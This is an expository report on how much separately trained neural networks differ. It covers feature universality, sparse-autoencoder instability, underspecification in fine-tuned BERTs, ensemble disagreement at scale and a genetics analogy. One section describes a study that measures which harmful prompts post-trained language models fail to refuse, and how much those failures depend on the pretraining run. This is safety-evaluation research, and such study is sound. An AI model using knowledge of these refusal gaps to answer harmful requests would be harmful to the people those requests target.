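In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as a curve or a dog's head. Weights connect these features into circuits, which carry out small computations. They also proposed what is now called the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle, which they found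 in every nontrivial vision model they examined carefully. They called the hypothesis speculative and compared their claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Universality is a stronger claim than canalization against the random seed, because it also covers different architectures and tasks. Whether universality holds depends on how similar two structures must be to count as analogous.

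### Five standards of sameness

| Standard | Two networks are the same if |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight has the same value |
| Reordering | The weights match once the neurons of one network are in a different order |
| Rotation | The activity matches once a rotation has changed the coordinates of one network |
| Subspace | A group of features occupies the same plane, or the same larger region, in both |
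| Algorithm | Both follow the same steps, whichever features they use |

Runs with different seeds fail the first standard. Reordering came up earlier, in the discussion of loss barriers. Rotation matters most for a transformer's residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

Suppose two networks each use two of these numbers to record how much a text is about food and how formal it is. Network A records food along the direction (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1). Network B uses (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For a text with a food value of 3 and a formality value of 1, network A holds (3, 1), while network B holds

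3 · (0.8, 0.6) + 1 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6).

Someone who had learned from network A that the first number measures food would read 1.8 in network B instead of 3. Swapping B's two numbers would give 2.6, which is also wrong. But B still contains all the information, since reading along B's food direction gives 0.8 · 1.8 + 0.6 · 2.6 = 3.

The two networks can also produce identical outputs. Let h be the activity in network A and R the rotation, so that network B holds Rh. If a later layer of A multiplies h by the weights W, the same layer of B can use W·Rᵀ, where Rᵀ reverses the rotation:

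(W·Rᵀ)(R·h) = W·h.

Rotating the activity of neurons that replace negative values with zero changes the result, because each neuron applies its cutoff separately. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the result.

If both networks also have a third number that they use for something else, the food and formality directions still differ between the networks but lie in the same plane. The networks therefore match by the subspace standard.

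### Attention heads in retrained models

Attention patterns avoid the coordinate problem because they relate tokens to one another, and the tokens are the same in every run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used these patterns to compare retrained language models of 26 designs. They trained 50 seeds of each 2-, 4- or 8-layer design and 5 of each 12-layer design.

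For every head in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another run. They measured similarity by the cosine

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

where u and v list the two heads' attention weights on a prompt, and averaged it over a set of prompts. In one 8-layer model, the average score of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly.

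A score of 0.70 indicates less agreement than it seems to. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even two very different heads have a positive score. For example, if the second token of a two-token prompt gives 90 percent of its attention to the first token in one head and 10 percent in the other, the heads' attention vectors are (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.1, 0.9), and their cosine is 0.65. The first token's fixed attention to itself contributes less to the score in longer prompts, which may partly explain why Bali and colleagues measured lower stability on them.

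Replacing Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay as a separate step, made attention heads more alike across seeds in the 8- and 12-layer models. Perplexity barely changed, so comparing losses would have missed this buffering against the seed. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, so AdamW may work by limiting weight growth. QK norm limits the effect of that growth on attention, so it is worth testing whether QK norm also makes heads more repeatable.

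The unstable heads do contribute to predictions. Disabling them tended to do more harm in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream was more similar between runs than the heads were, which could help explain how runs with different heads give similar outputs. However, this comparison is loose because it uses a different similarity measure for each.

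### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Many researchers think a layer represents far more features than it has neurons, so they can't find the features by examining neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that they train to break a layer's activity into features. Given a list h of activity values, it computes

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec.

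The encoder converts h into a much longer list z with one entry for each possible feature. The function σ sets most entries to zero, and the common TopK version keeps only the k largest. The decoder then adds up one direction for each active feature to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to reduce |h − ĥ|². After training, the columns of W_dec form a dictionary of feature directions, and researchers infer what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

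The autoencoder starts from random weights of its own. Two dictionaries can therefore differ even when they describe exactly the same network.

### One network, many dictionaries

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this variation by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of a single GPT-2 model, using the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if at least one feature direction in that autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

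About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, while about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. The share of these rare features ranged from 0.3 to 11.8 percent when Gerasimov and colleagues tried other types of autoencoder and other settings on the same layer. The network never changed, so this variation came entirely from the autoencoders. The most repeatable type also reconstructed the layer less accurately, so repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose an autoencoder.

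The unstable features mattered less individually, since removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable features did. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11.3 percent for stable features.

The individual features rarely reappeared, but the region they spanned was similar across dictionaries. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained on this data found the first 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, as in the food and formality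 example, and each autoencoder learned a different set.

In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned a much larger region, with an effective dimension about 60 percent of the layer's. Runs that share so large a region agree much less closely than runs that share a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data show a possible cause of instability, not the cause of every unstable feature.

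They repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Few of its features were stable, but the automatic descriptions could still score well. Checking whether a feature reappears can therefore reveal a problem even when the feature's description is convincing.

The size of the dictionary also matters. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text) from one fixed Google model. At each of three sizes, they trained two autoencoders with different seeds and counted the one-to-one matches between them, again with a cosine of at least 0.7.

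| Features in each dictionary | Features with a match | Share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that matched fell as dictionaries got larger, but the number of matching features grew 38-fold. Peng and colleagues propose that a network has a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. As they predicted, common features were more likely to have matches in every larger dictionary. Large dictionaries may therefore be less repeatable because they include more rare features. The largest dictionaries also allowed 64 active features at once, compared with 32 for the other two sizes, so size wasn't the only difference.

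None of these figures shows how much two training runs differ. Peng and colleagues compared the Google model with an Nvidia one, using dictionaries of 131,072 features. About 11,000 features had matching patterns of activity at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 did at 0.5. Some of the mismatch must come from the autoencoders, but without a second seed at that size, we can't tell how much.

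### Rotation between Pythia runs

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared separately trained networks, using nine PolyPythia runs with 70 million weights. The test was whether an autoencoder trained on one run could reconstruct the activity of another, measured by the explained variance

EV = 1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²,

where E is an average over tokens and h̄ is the average activity. A perfect reconstruction has an EV of 1, and always guessing h̄ gives 0. In the later layers the autoencoder did worse than guessing, with an average EV below zero. McCann then found the single rotation that best aligned the two runs on one batch of text. Applied to the rotated activity, the same autoencoder reached an EV of 0.85 to 0.99.

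The rotations between runs looked random. A random rotation matrix in d dimensions is at a distance of about √(2d) from the identity matrix, which represents no rotation. For these 512-dimensional networks, that distance is 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. For the rotation between an early and a late checkpoint of one run, the distance was 16.81. A feature direction found in one run therefore can't simply be reused in another, or even much later in the same run.

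The high EV is weaker evidence that the runs share individual features. In a parallel experiment on tiny transformers that process brackets, the EV after rotation was 0.976 to 0.990, but random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity scored 0.94 to 0.98. A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Rotation therefore accounts for part of the difference between runs, but much of it remains.

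Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each run, the decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with average best cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann suggests that only the encoders are out of alignment, but an encoder and its decoder use the same coordinates, so a rotation should affect both. The matches could arise if the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many features barely changed during training. Until someone resolves this, the matches are poor evidence of shared features.

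The tiny bracket models also show that components can play different roles in models with similar outputs. McCann disabled each of ten components in one model and used the resulting damage to predict the damage in four others, after aligning their weights as well as possible. The correlations between predicted and actual damage were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models' outputs were nearly the same.

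### The same algorithm in different mixtures

Small mathematical tasks let researchers compare algorithms directly, because they can work out how a network reaches its answers. One such task is modular addition, used in Hu and colleagues' grokking runs, in which the network adds numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a number n. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that small transformers place the numbers on circles and add their angles.

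On a circle with frequency k, the number x sits at kx/n of a full turn. When n = 7, the correct answer to 3 + 5 is 1. With k = 1, the angles add up to 3/7 + 5/7 = 8/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 1/7, where the number 1 sits. With k = 2, they add up to 6/7 + 10/7 = 16/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/7, where the number 1 sits on this circle.

In a simplified form, the network gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b the score

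Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

adding over the frequencies it has learned. The score is highest for the correct remainder. With n = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and its closest rival 0.998, so combining several frequencies makes the choice much clearer. The transformers used between three and eight. Two runs with different frequencies follow the same algorithm, but their individual features don't match.

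*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the comparison to groups, which are sets of operations where doing one operation after another is equivalent to a single operation in the set. For example, one shuffle of a pack of cards followed by another is also a shuffle. The networks learned to replace each operation with a matrix and multiply the matrices. Most groups allow several such sets of matrices, called representations, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. Networks used this method across groups and architectures, but which representations they learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed and the hyperparameters. The paper calls this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network would learn the same representations. In this report's terms, training canalized the method but not the choice of representations.

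Other researchers dispute even the weak version. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found that the networks relied on cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move a particular card to the top. Another team found that changing the hyperparameters could lead to a different mechanism for modular addition. The paper itself argues that a single abstract algorithm nonetheless covers the networks trained on modular addition. A more abstract description usually fits more runs but gives less detail about how any one of them works.

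The random seed can also change the layer in which a mechanism forms. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a model trained from one additional seed reached comparable accuracy on widely separated brackets, but its specialized attention was in layer 0 instead of layer 1, which the main mechanism used.

### The same picture from different networks

The method that produces a network can also affect its internal structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took networks that visitors to Picbreeder had evolved, including one that draws a skull, and converted them into an ordinary layered form without changing what they compute. They also trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could display each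 neuron's complete behavior as a picture.

Neurons in the evolved networks often corresponded to coherent parts of the image, whereas those in the trained networks produced disorganized patchworks. Changing a weight tended to alter the image in an organized way in the evolved networks but distorted it incoherently in the trained ones. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because concepts that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, for instance, the neurons that change a person's hair color might also change the leaves in the background.

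This is a difference between recipes rather than between seeds, and the comparison doesn't isolate its cause. Picbreeder had no target image, whereas gradient descent had a fixed architecture and only the finished image to copy. Every target was an image an evolved network could already draw, which may have favored evolution. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general, and they expect evolution toward a fixed target to produce fractured networks too. They suspect large language models have the same problem, but their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single image.

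*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses these pairs of networks to study later training, and argues that the organized networks are better protected against catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys an earlier ability. If so, the internal differences are cryptic variation that affects how much the networks forget when training resumes.

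### Confirming a structure across runs and through training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should confirm a structure in other runs, and trace it through training, before treating it as a general finding. In their view, anyone who compares seeds is already treating seed-specific details as noise, so they should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same between runs. For example, naming one neuron in layer 8 as the detector of indirect objects would be too specific. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that the overall mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while the individual components involved kept changing.

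Their main success is the induction head, a head that copies patterns. Aoyama and colleagues studied when it forms, and Olsson and colleagues found that it forms at the same time as models get better at using earlier text. Later studies confirmed this connection in other settings and found its limits. For example, models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized it.

Biderman and colleagues contrast this with selective neurons, which respond to a single class of image. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand image classifiers until researchers found that they harmed performance. A later study traced them to the beginning of training and concluded that they were vestigial, like the tailbone in Saphra's comparison. Checking more seeds might not have revealed the mistake, because vestigial structures, like useful ones, can appear in every run.

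## Whether runs behave alike on unfamiliar inputs

Two networks with different internal structures can give nearly the same answers on one test and very different answers on another. Training runs that use the same recipe usually score about the same on a standard test set, which contains only familiar kinds of input because it comes from the same source as the training data. Their scores can differ widely on inputs that the training data didn't cover.

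### A hundred fine-tuned BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's text model BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. A model can do well on MNLI by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. A diagnostic test called HANS includes pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The nurse called the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot called the nurse". The table shows accuracy across the 100 runs.

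| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI, new examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last three rows contain only pairs on which the shortcut fails, and guessing would score 50 percent on them. On MNLI, the runs also agreed about individual examples, with any two giving the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples.

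The passive sentences show that canalization can also produce a consistent mistake. In nearly every run, the model predicted that "The nurse was called by the pilot" implies "The nurse called the pilot". A researcher who looked only at the variance across runs would rate this behavior as highly reproducible.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. They expected even more variation if BERT's pretraining were also repeated.

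### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation and described the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. These models may still behave differently on other kinds of data. A flaw in the training data that rewards a shortcut is a different problem, because it should lead every run to make the same mistake, as the BERT runs did on passive sentences.

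A network with two weights shows how underspecification can arise. It computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and in every training example both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1. The squared error is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The loss has the same slope for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount. With a small enough learning rate, training brings w₁ + w₂ to 1 from any starting point but never changes w₁ − w₂. On the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the trained network outputs w₁ − w₂, which still has its initial value. If the initial weights are independent and each has variance σ², the output's variance between seeds is zero on the training input and 2σ² on the new one. Training has therefore canalized the output only on the training input. The remaining difference between runs is cryptic variation, because it appears only on the unfamiliar input.

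D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in full-sized image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, and accuracy on new photographs averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When they heavily pixelated those new photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Both tests used the same number of photographs, so the wider spread can't be due to a smaller test.

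Runs with similar average scores can also disagree about individual images. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51 percent of the images, compared with 16 percent on ImageNet.

For the language test, they pretrained a larger version of BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 percent, while scores on HANS and other diagnostic tests varied much more. Models from different pretraining runs differed systematically, so part of the variation came from pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues had held fixed. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the highest MNLI accuracy would do little to find one that avoids the shortcuts.

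### Clusters of strategies

The text classifiers in Saphra's essay in The Gradient include McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues measured loss barriers between these runs on ordinary MNLI examples. They used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between two networks. It also detects a bump in the loss when the loss otherwise falls along the line.

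The runs fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each and higher barriers between them. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, so they failed when subject and object were swapped. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but they were also more likely to treat any complete clause within a sentence as implied by it. This is a mistake for "If the nurse slept, the pilot left", which doesn't imply that the nurse slept.

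Juneja and colleagues found the two clusters without using HANS, but a model's position relative to them still predicted its HANS accuracy. Sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a model, predicted that accuracy much less well. They also found clusters that predicted behavior on a second task, recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing. When they applied neuron matching, the neurons of different runs already lined up without reordering, so the barriers probably reflect real differences in what the networks compute.

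*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) says that dividing the BERT runs by HANS accuracy is essentially equivalent to dividing them by loss barriers. This somewhat overstates the original result. Juneja and colleagues found a gradual relationship, in which models near the edge of the better cluster behaved a little more like those in the other cluster. The two clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, not just on HANS.

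### Real differences and test noise

Some of the variation between runs comes from the test. Two models with the same underlying error rate will usually get different scores on a few hundred questions, because each happens to miss different ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from differences that would remain on a test with unlimited questions. It reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task.

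For BERT-Base, the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation across runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Test noise therefore accounted for most of the apparent variation in BERT-Base but only a small part of it in BERT-Large. Test noise is far too small to explain a range like the 0 to 66 percent on HANS, but it matters for smaller differences between runs.

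### A twin study of refusals

Behavior on unfamiliar inputs matters for safety because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests but can't train them on every request they will receive. Chang and colleagues tested whether models trained the same way fail to refuse the same prompts.

Chang and colleagues began with 75 pretrained models of a billion weights each, from a public collection called DataDecide. The models share an architecture and differ only in training text and pretraining seed, with 25 versions of the text and three seeds for each. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice per model with different seeds, for a total of 150 models.

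Each model answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times. An automated judge classified each answer as a refusal or not, which gave every model a failure rate for every prompt. Chang and colleagues then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

The design borrows from studies of human twins. Two models that share a pretraining run and differ only in the post-training seed are "twins". Other pairs share the recipe but not the pretraining run, and the rest share neither. If twins agree more than other models trained on the same text, the extra agreement must come from the shared pretraining run. These twins are more alike than identical human twins, which correspond to separate runs of one recipe. They resemble two copies of one adult animal that later had slightly different experiences.

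Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If the true rate is 50 percent, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. From this they calculated a reliability ρ for the full set of 20 answers. The corrected correlation between models a and b is

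r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b).

In one group of 12 models trained on the same text, the raw correlation between twins averaged 0.930. Correcting for their reliabilities, which were about 0.945, raises it to 0.984.

Across the 25 recipes, the corrected correlation averaged 0.984 for twins, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs of one recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Twins agreed more than other models of the same recipe in every recipe.

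The correlation of 0.779 between models from different recipes overstates how alike they behave. There are prompts that nearly all models refuse and others that nearly all fail on, which raises the correlation between any two models. Chang and colleagues could estimate this shared difficulty for a subset of prompts, and when they subtracted it, the gap between twins and other models of the same recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

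The judge often labeled refusals as failures. Its labels gave an average failure rate of about 53 percent, but human checks suggested a rate closer to 28 percent. Because twins gave similar answers, the judge could have made the same errors on both and exaggerated their agreement. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. The uncorrected correlation was still higher for twins than for other pairs, by 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The gap also stayed about the same when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in post-training with data from other sources.

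### Starting again from the same seed

The twins' agreement might have come from sharing a pretraining seed. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. They also trained two models that each combined the initial weights from one seed with the data order from another. All of these models then received the usual post-training.

| What the two models share, besides the recipe | Corrected correlation |
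|---|---:|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 |
| One seed, separate runs | 0.844 |
| Neither seed nor run | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed accounted for less than a fifth of the gap in agreement between separate runs and twins. On harmless prompts, models from the same seed even agreed slightly less than models from different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851). Twins therefore agree mainly because they share one finished set of pretrained weights. This fits the earlier finding that rounding differences make two runs with the same seed diverge.

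Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for models in the same comparison that shared neither. The comparison involved only four pretrained models, and every pair that shared one factor also differed in hardware and software, which could have hidden a small effect. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) likewise found that how well small transformers generalized after fine-tuning depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, not on either alone.

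### How often models fail, and on which prompts

The training text had a much larger effect on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variance in the models' average failure rates to the text, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed.

The correlations allow a similar calculation for individual prompts. Suppose a model's failure rate on a prompt is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all models, one from the text, one from the pretraining run and one from the post-training seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variance that comes from the parts they share. The common part therefore accounts for 0.779 of the variance, the text for 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032, the pretraining run for 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173, and the post-training seed for 1 − 0.984 = 0.016.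 Leaving out the common part and rescaling the others gives the last column below.

| Source of difference between models | Average failure rate | Failure rates on individual prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training text | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 78% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 7% |

The figures for the average are uncertain, since the interval for the text runs from 12 to 70 percent, but they still differ greatly from those for individual prompts. Relative to the differences between recipes, the average failure rate is more canalized against the pretraining seed than the pattern of failures across individual prompts.

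Averaging probably explains much of this. If one run fails more often than another on some prompts and less often on others, the differences partly cancel over 3,212 prompts, as uneven growth rates cancel across a normal sepal. A difference remains in the average only if one run tends to fail more often than the other on many prompts at once.

That tendency is still strong enough to make single models misleading. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes by the average failure rate of one model from each. The resulting order disagreed with the averages of all six models per recipe 23.4 percent of the time. Using three pretraining runs instead of one would reduce the typical error in a recipe's average from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

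Individual failures carry over even less reliably. When a model failed on a prompt at least nine times in ten, its twin did too in 75 percent of cases. The figure was 61 percent for a model from another pretraining run on the same text and 59 percent for a model trained on different text.

The pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched each model to the most similar of 75 candidate patterns, one from each run, and the match came from the same run every time. With just fifty randomly chosen prompts, they were right 98 percent of the time. When a run hadn't contributed to the reference patterns, they could identify its training text only 48 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent by guessing.

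### Does disagreement shrink in larger models?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement between language models changes with size. They grouped models into ensembles, whose members' predictions they combined, and defined the spread as

spread = average loss of the members − loss of the combined prediction.

If all the members make the same prediction, combining them changes nothing and the spread is zero. Suppose instead that one member gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and another gives them 20 and 80 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling gives 50 percent each. Whichever token comes next, the members' average loss is 0.92 and the combined loss is 0.69. The spread is the difference between the two losses, which is 0.22 when calculated before rounding.

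In the families they studied, the spread fell approximately as

spread ∝ N^(−γ),

where N is the number of weights and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduced the spread by only 17 to 37 percent. Halving it would take a model at least 32 times larger, and thousands of times larger at the low end of the range. Some of the families consist of models that differ only in their seeds, but one compares two generations of Qwen models, which also had different training data.

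Larger models differed less from run to run, but the error shared by all runs fell even faster as models grew. A growing share of the remaining error therefore depends on the particular run. The size of that share is uncertain because calculating it requires an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach.

The spread was higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, but it still declined with model size. On ordinary text, it declined more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict. The decline with size agrees with what Fehlauer and colleagues found in the smaller PolyPythia models.

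For models that branched from one run after a fraction b/T of training, the share of the spread that disappeared was about

0.857 · (b/T)^0.445,

or 63 percent for models that separated halfway through. By contrast, models that differed only in their initial weights disagreed almost as much as those that also differed in data order, with a spread only about 4 percent lower. Both results are consistent with the refusal study, in which a shared pretraining run made models much more alike but shared initial weights did not.

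If the trend continued from a billion weights to a trillion, about 25 to 60 percent of the spread would remain, so size alone probably won't make separate runs interchangeable. But the spread is an average over ordinary text and may not predict how models respond to a small set of unusual requests. The fine-tuned BERTs show that a larger model can even vary more between runs than a smaller one.

The evidence on refusals covers models with up to a billion weights. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison at two smaller sizes, using one of the 25 text collections. The gap between twins and other models of the same recipe was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and repeating the test on larger models would take a lot of computing time. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights,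 and each took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

Larger models may also behave differently because of how developers train them. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning stages of the post-training recipe they followed, reasoning that those stages added no safety data. They therefore did not test whether reinforcement learning makes refusals more alike across pretraining runs.

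## Decanalization and the prediction of learned behavior

A trait that hardly varies under one set of conditions can vary a great deal under another. In 2009 the geneticist Greg Gibson proposed that this has happened to human health. According to *Decanalization mediating gene-environment interactions in schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders*, he argued that millions of generations of stabilizing selection kept functions such as glucose metabolism and immunity close to an optimum. Diet, hygiene, city life and artificial light then quickly changed the human environment. In his view, the body damps variation less well in this new environment, so once harmless genetic variants now raise the risk of disease.

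### Have modern environments decanalized human traits?

*Lessons from Model Organisms* describes indirect evidence for Gibson's proposal. Many variants associated with disease are ancestral, and the protective variants arose later, in the human lineage, so harmful new mutations in humans can't easily explain these diseases. The size of a variant's effect also differs between populations. Both observations fit the proposal, but neither shows that people have lost any buffering.

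Obesity allows more direct tests. *Genetic associations with temporal shifts in obesity and severe obesity* used repeated measurements of 67,110 people in Norway between 1966 and 2019. Among 35-year-old men, obesity rose from 0.9 to 6.5 percent in the tenth with the lowest genetic risk and from 14.2 to 39.6 percent in the tenth with the highest. The gap grew from 13 to 33 percentage points, which looks like decanalization.

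However, the threshold model that fits Waddington's flies can produce these figures without any change in sensitivity. Suppose a man is obese whenever his normally distributed liability passes a fixed threshold. The increase in obesity then corresponds to a shift in liability of 0.85 standard deviations in the low-risk group and 0.81 in the high-risk group. The new environment could have pushed everyone toward obesity by about the same amount, and obesity could have risen more in the high-risk group because more of its members were already near the threshold.

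Body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, has no threshold. Wright, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic risk for high body mass index*, compared people born in Britain in 1946, 1958, 1970 and around 2001. At age 16, a genetic score one standard deviation higher was associated with a BMI 0.46 points higher in the 1946 group and 0.90 points higher in the 2001 group. The scores had a similar distribution in every group, so the same genetic differences had about twice the effect and contributed almost four times the variance. By the working definition, BMI had become less canalized against these variants.

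Yet the share of BMI variation that genes explained showed no clear, consistent change, possibly because the samples were too small. If that share really stayed the same, variation from other sources must have grown too. People may have become more sensitive to their surroundings, or their surroundings may have become more unequal.

*Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits* (Nagpal, Tandon and Gibson, 2022) compared people living under different conditions at the same time, using data on 408,925 UK Biobank participants. For BMI, the study tested 126 conditions, such as income or exercise habits. Genetic risk had a significantly larger effect in the less healthy group for 32 of them, and the reverse was true for only two. For waist-to-hip ratio, 8 conditions suggested decanalization and 20 suggested canalization. Cause and effect are hard to separate. For example,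 genetic risk was more strongly linked to obesity in slow walkers, but obesity can also make people walk slowly.

The evidence therefore supports decanalization for some traits, mainly BMI, rather than for human health in general. It also does not show that modern life has overwhelmed an evolved buffer. In the yeast experiment of *Gene-Environment Interactions in Stress Response Contribute Additively to a Genotype-Environment Interaction*, some strains grew extremely poorly under stress because they carried many slightly harmful variants. Stress made each variant more harmful, and the effects added up. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* describes another possibility, in which variants that selection once favored produce a trait that causes disease in the new environment.

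Whatever the cause, a genetic score that predicts BMI well in one generation can give a wrong estimate of how much genes matter in the next. Hallgrimsson and colleagues also suggest that canalization confounds attempts to predict traits from genes. Predictions about neural networks have a similar problem when the training recipe changes.

### Decanalization in training

Changing recipe A to recipe B decanalizes a trait Y if

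Var(Y | B, P) > Var(Y | A, P),

where the distribution of perturbations P is the same for both. For example, ten seeds might produce nearly equal refusal rates with one data mixture and widely different rates with another. The change of mixture has then decanalized the refusal rate.

The extra variance can arise because runs that used to reach the same outcome now reach different ones, or because a later stage of training exposes differences the runs already had.

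### Data mixtures that split the seeds

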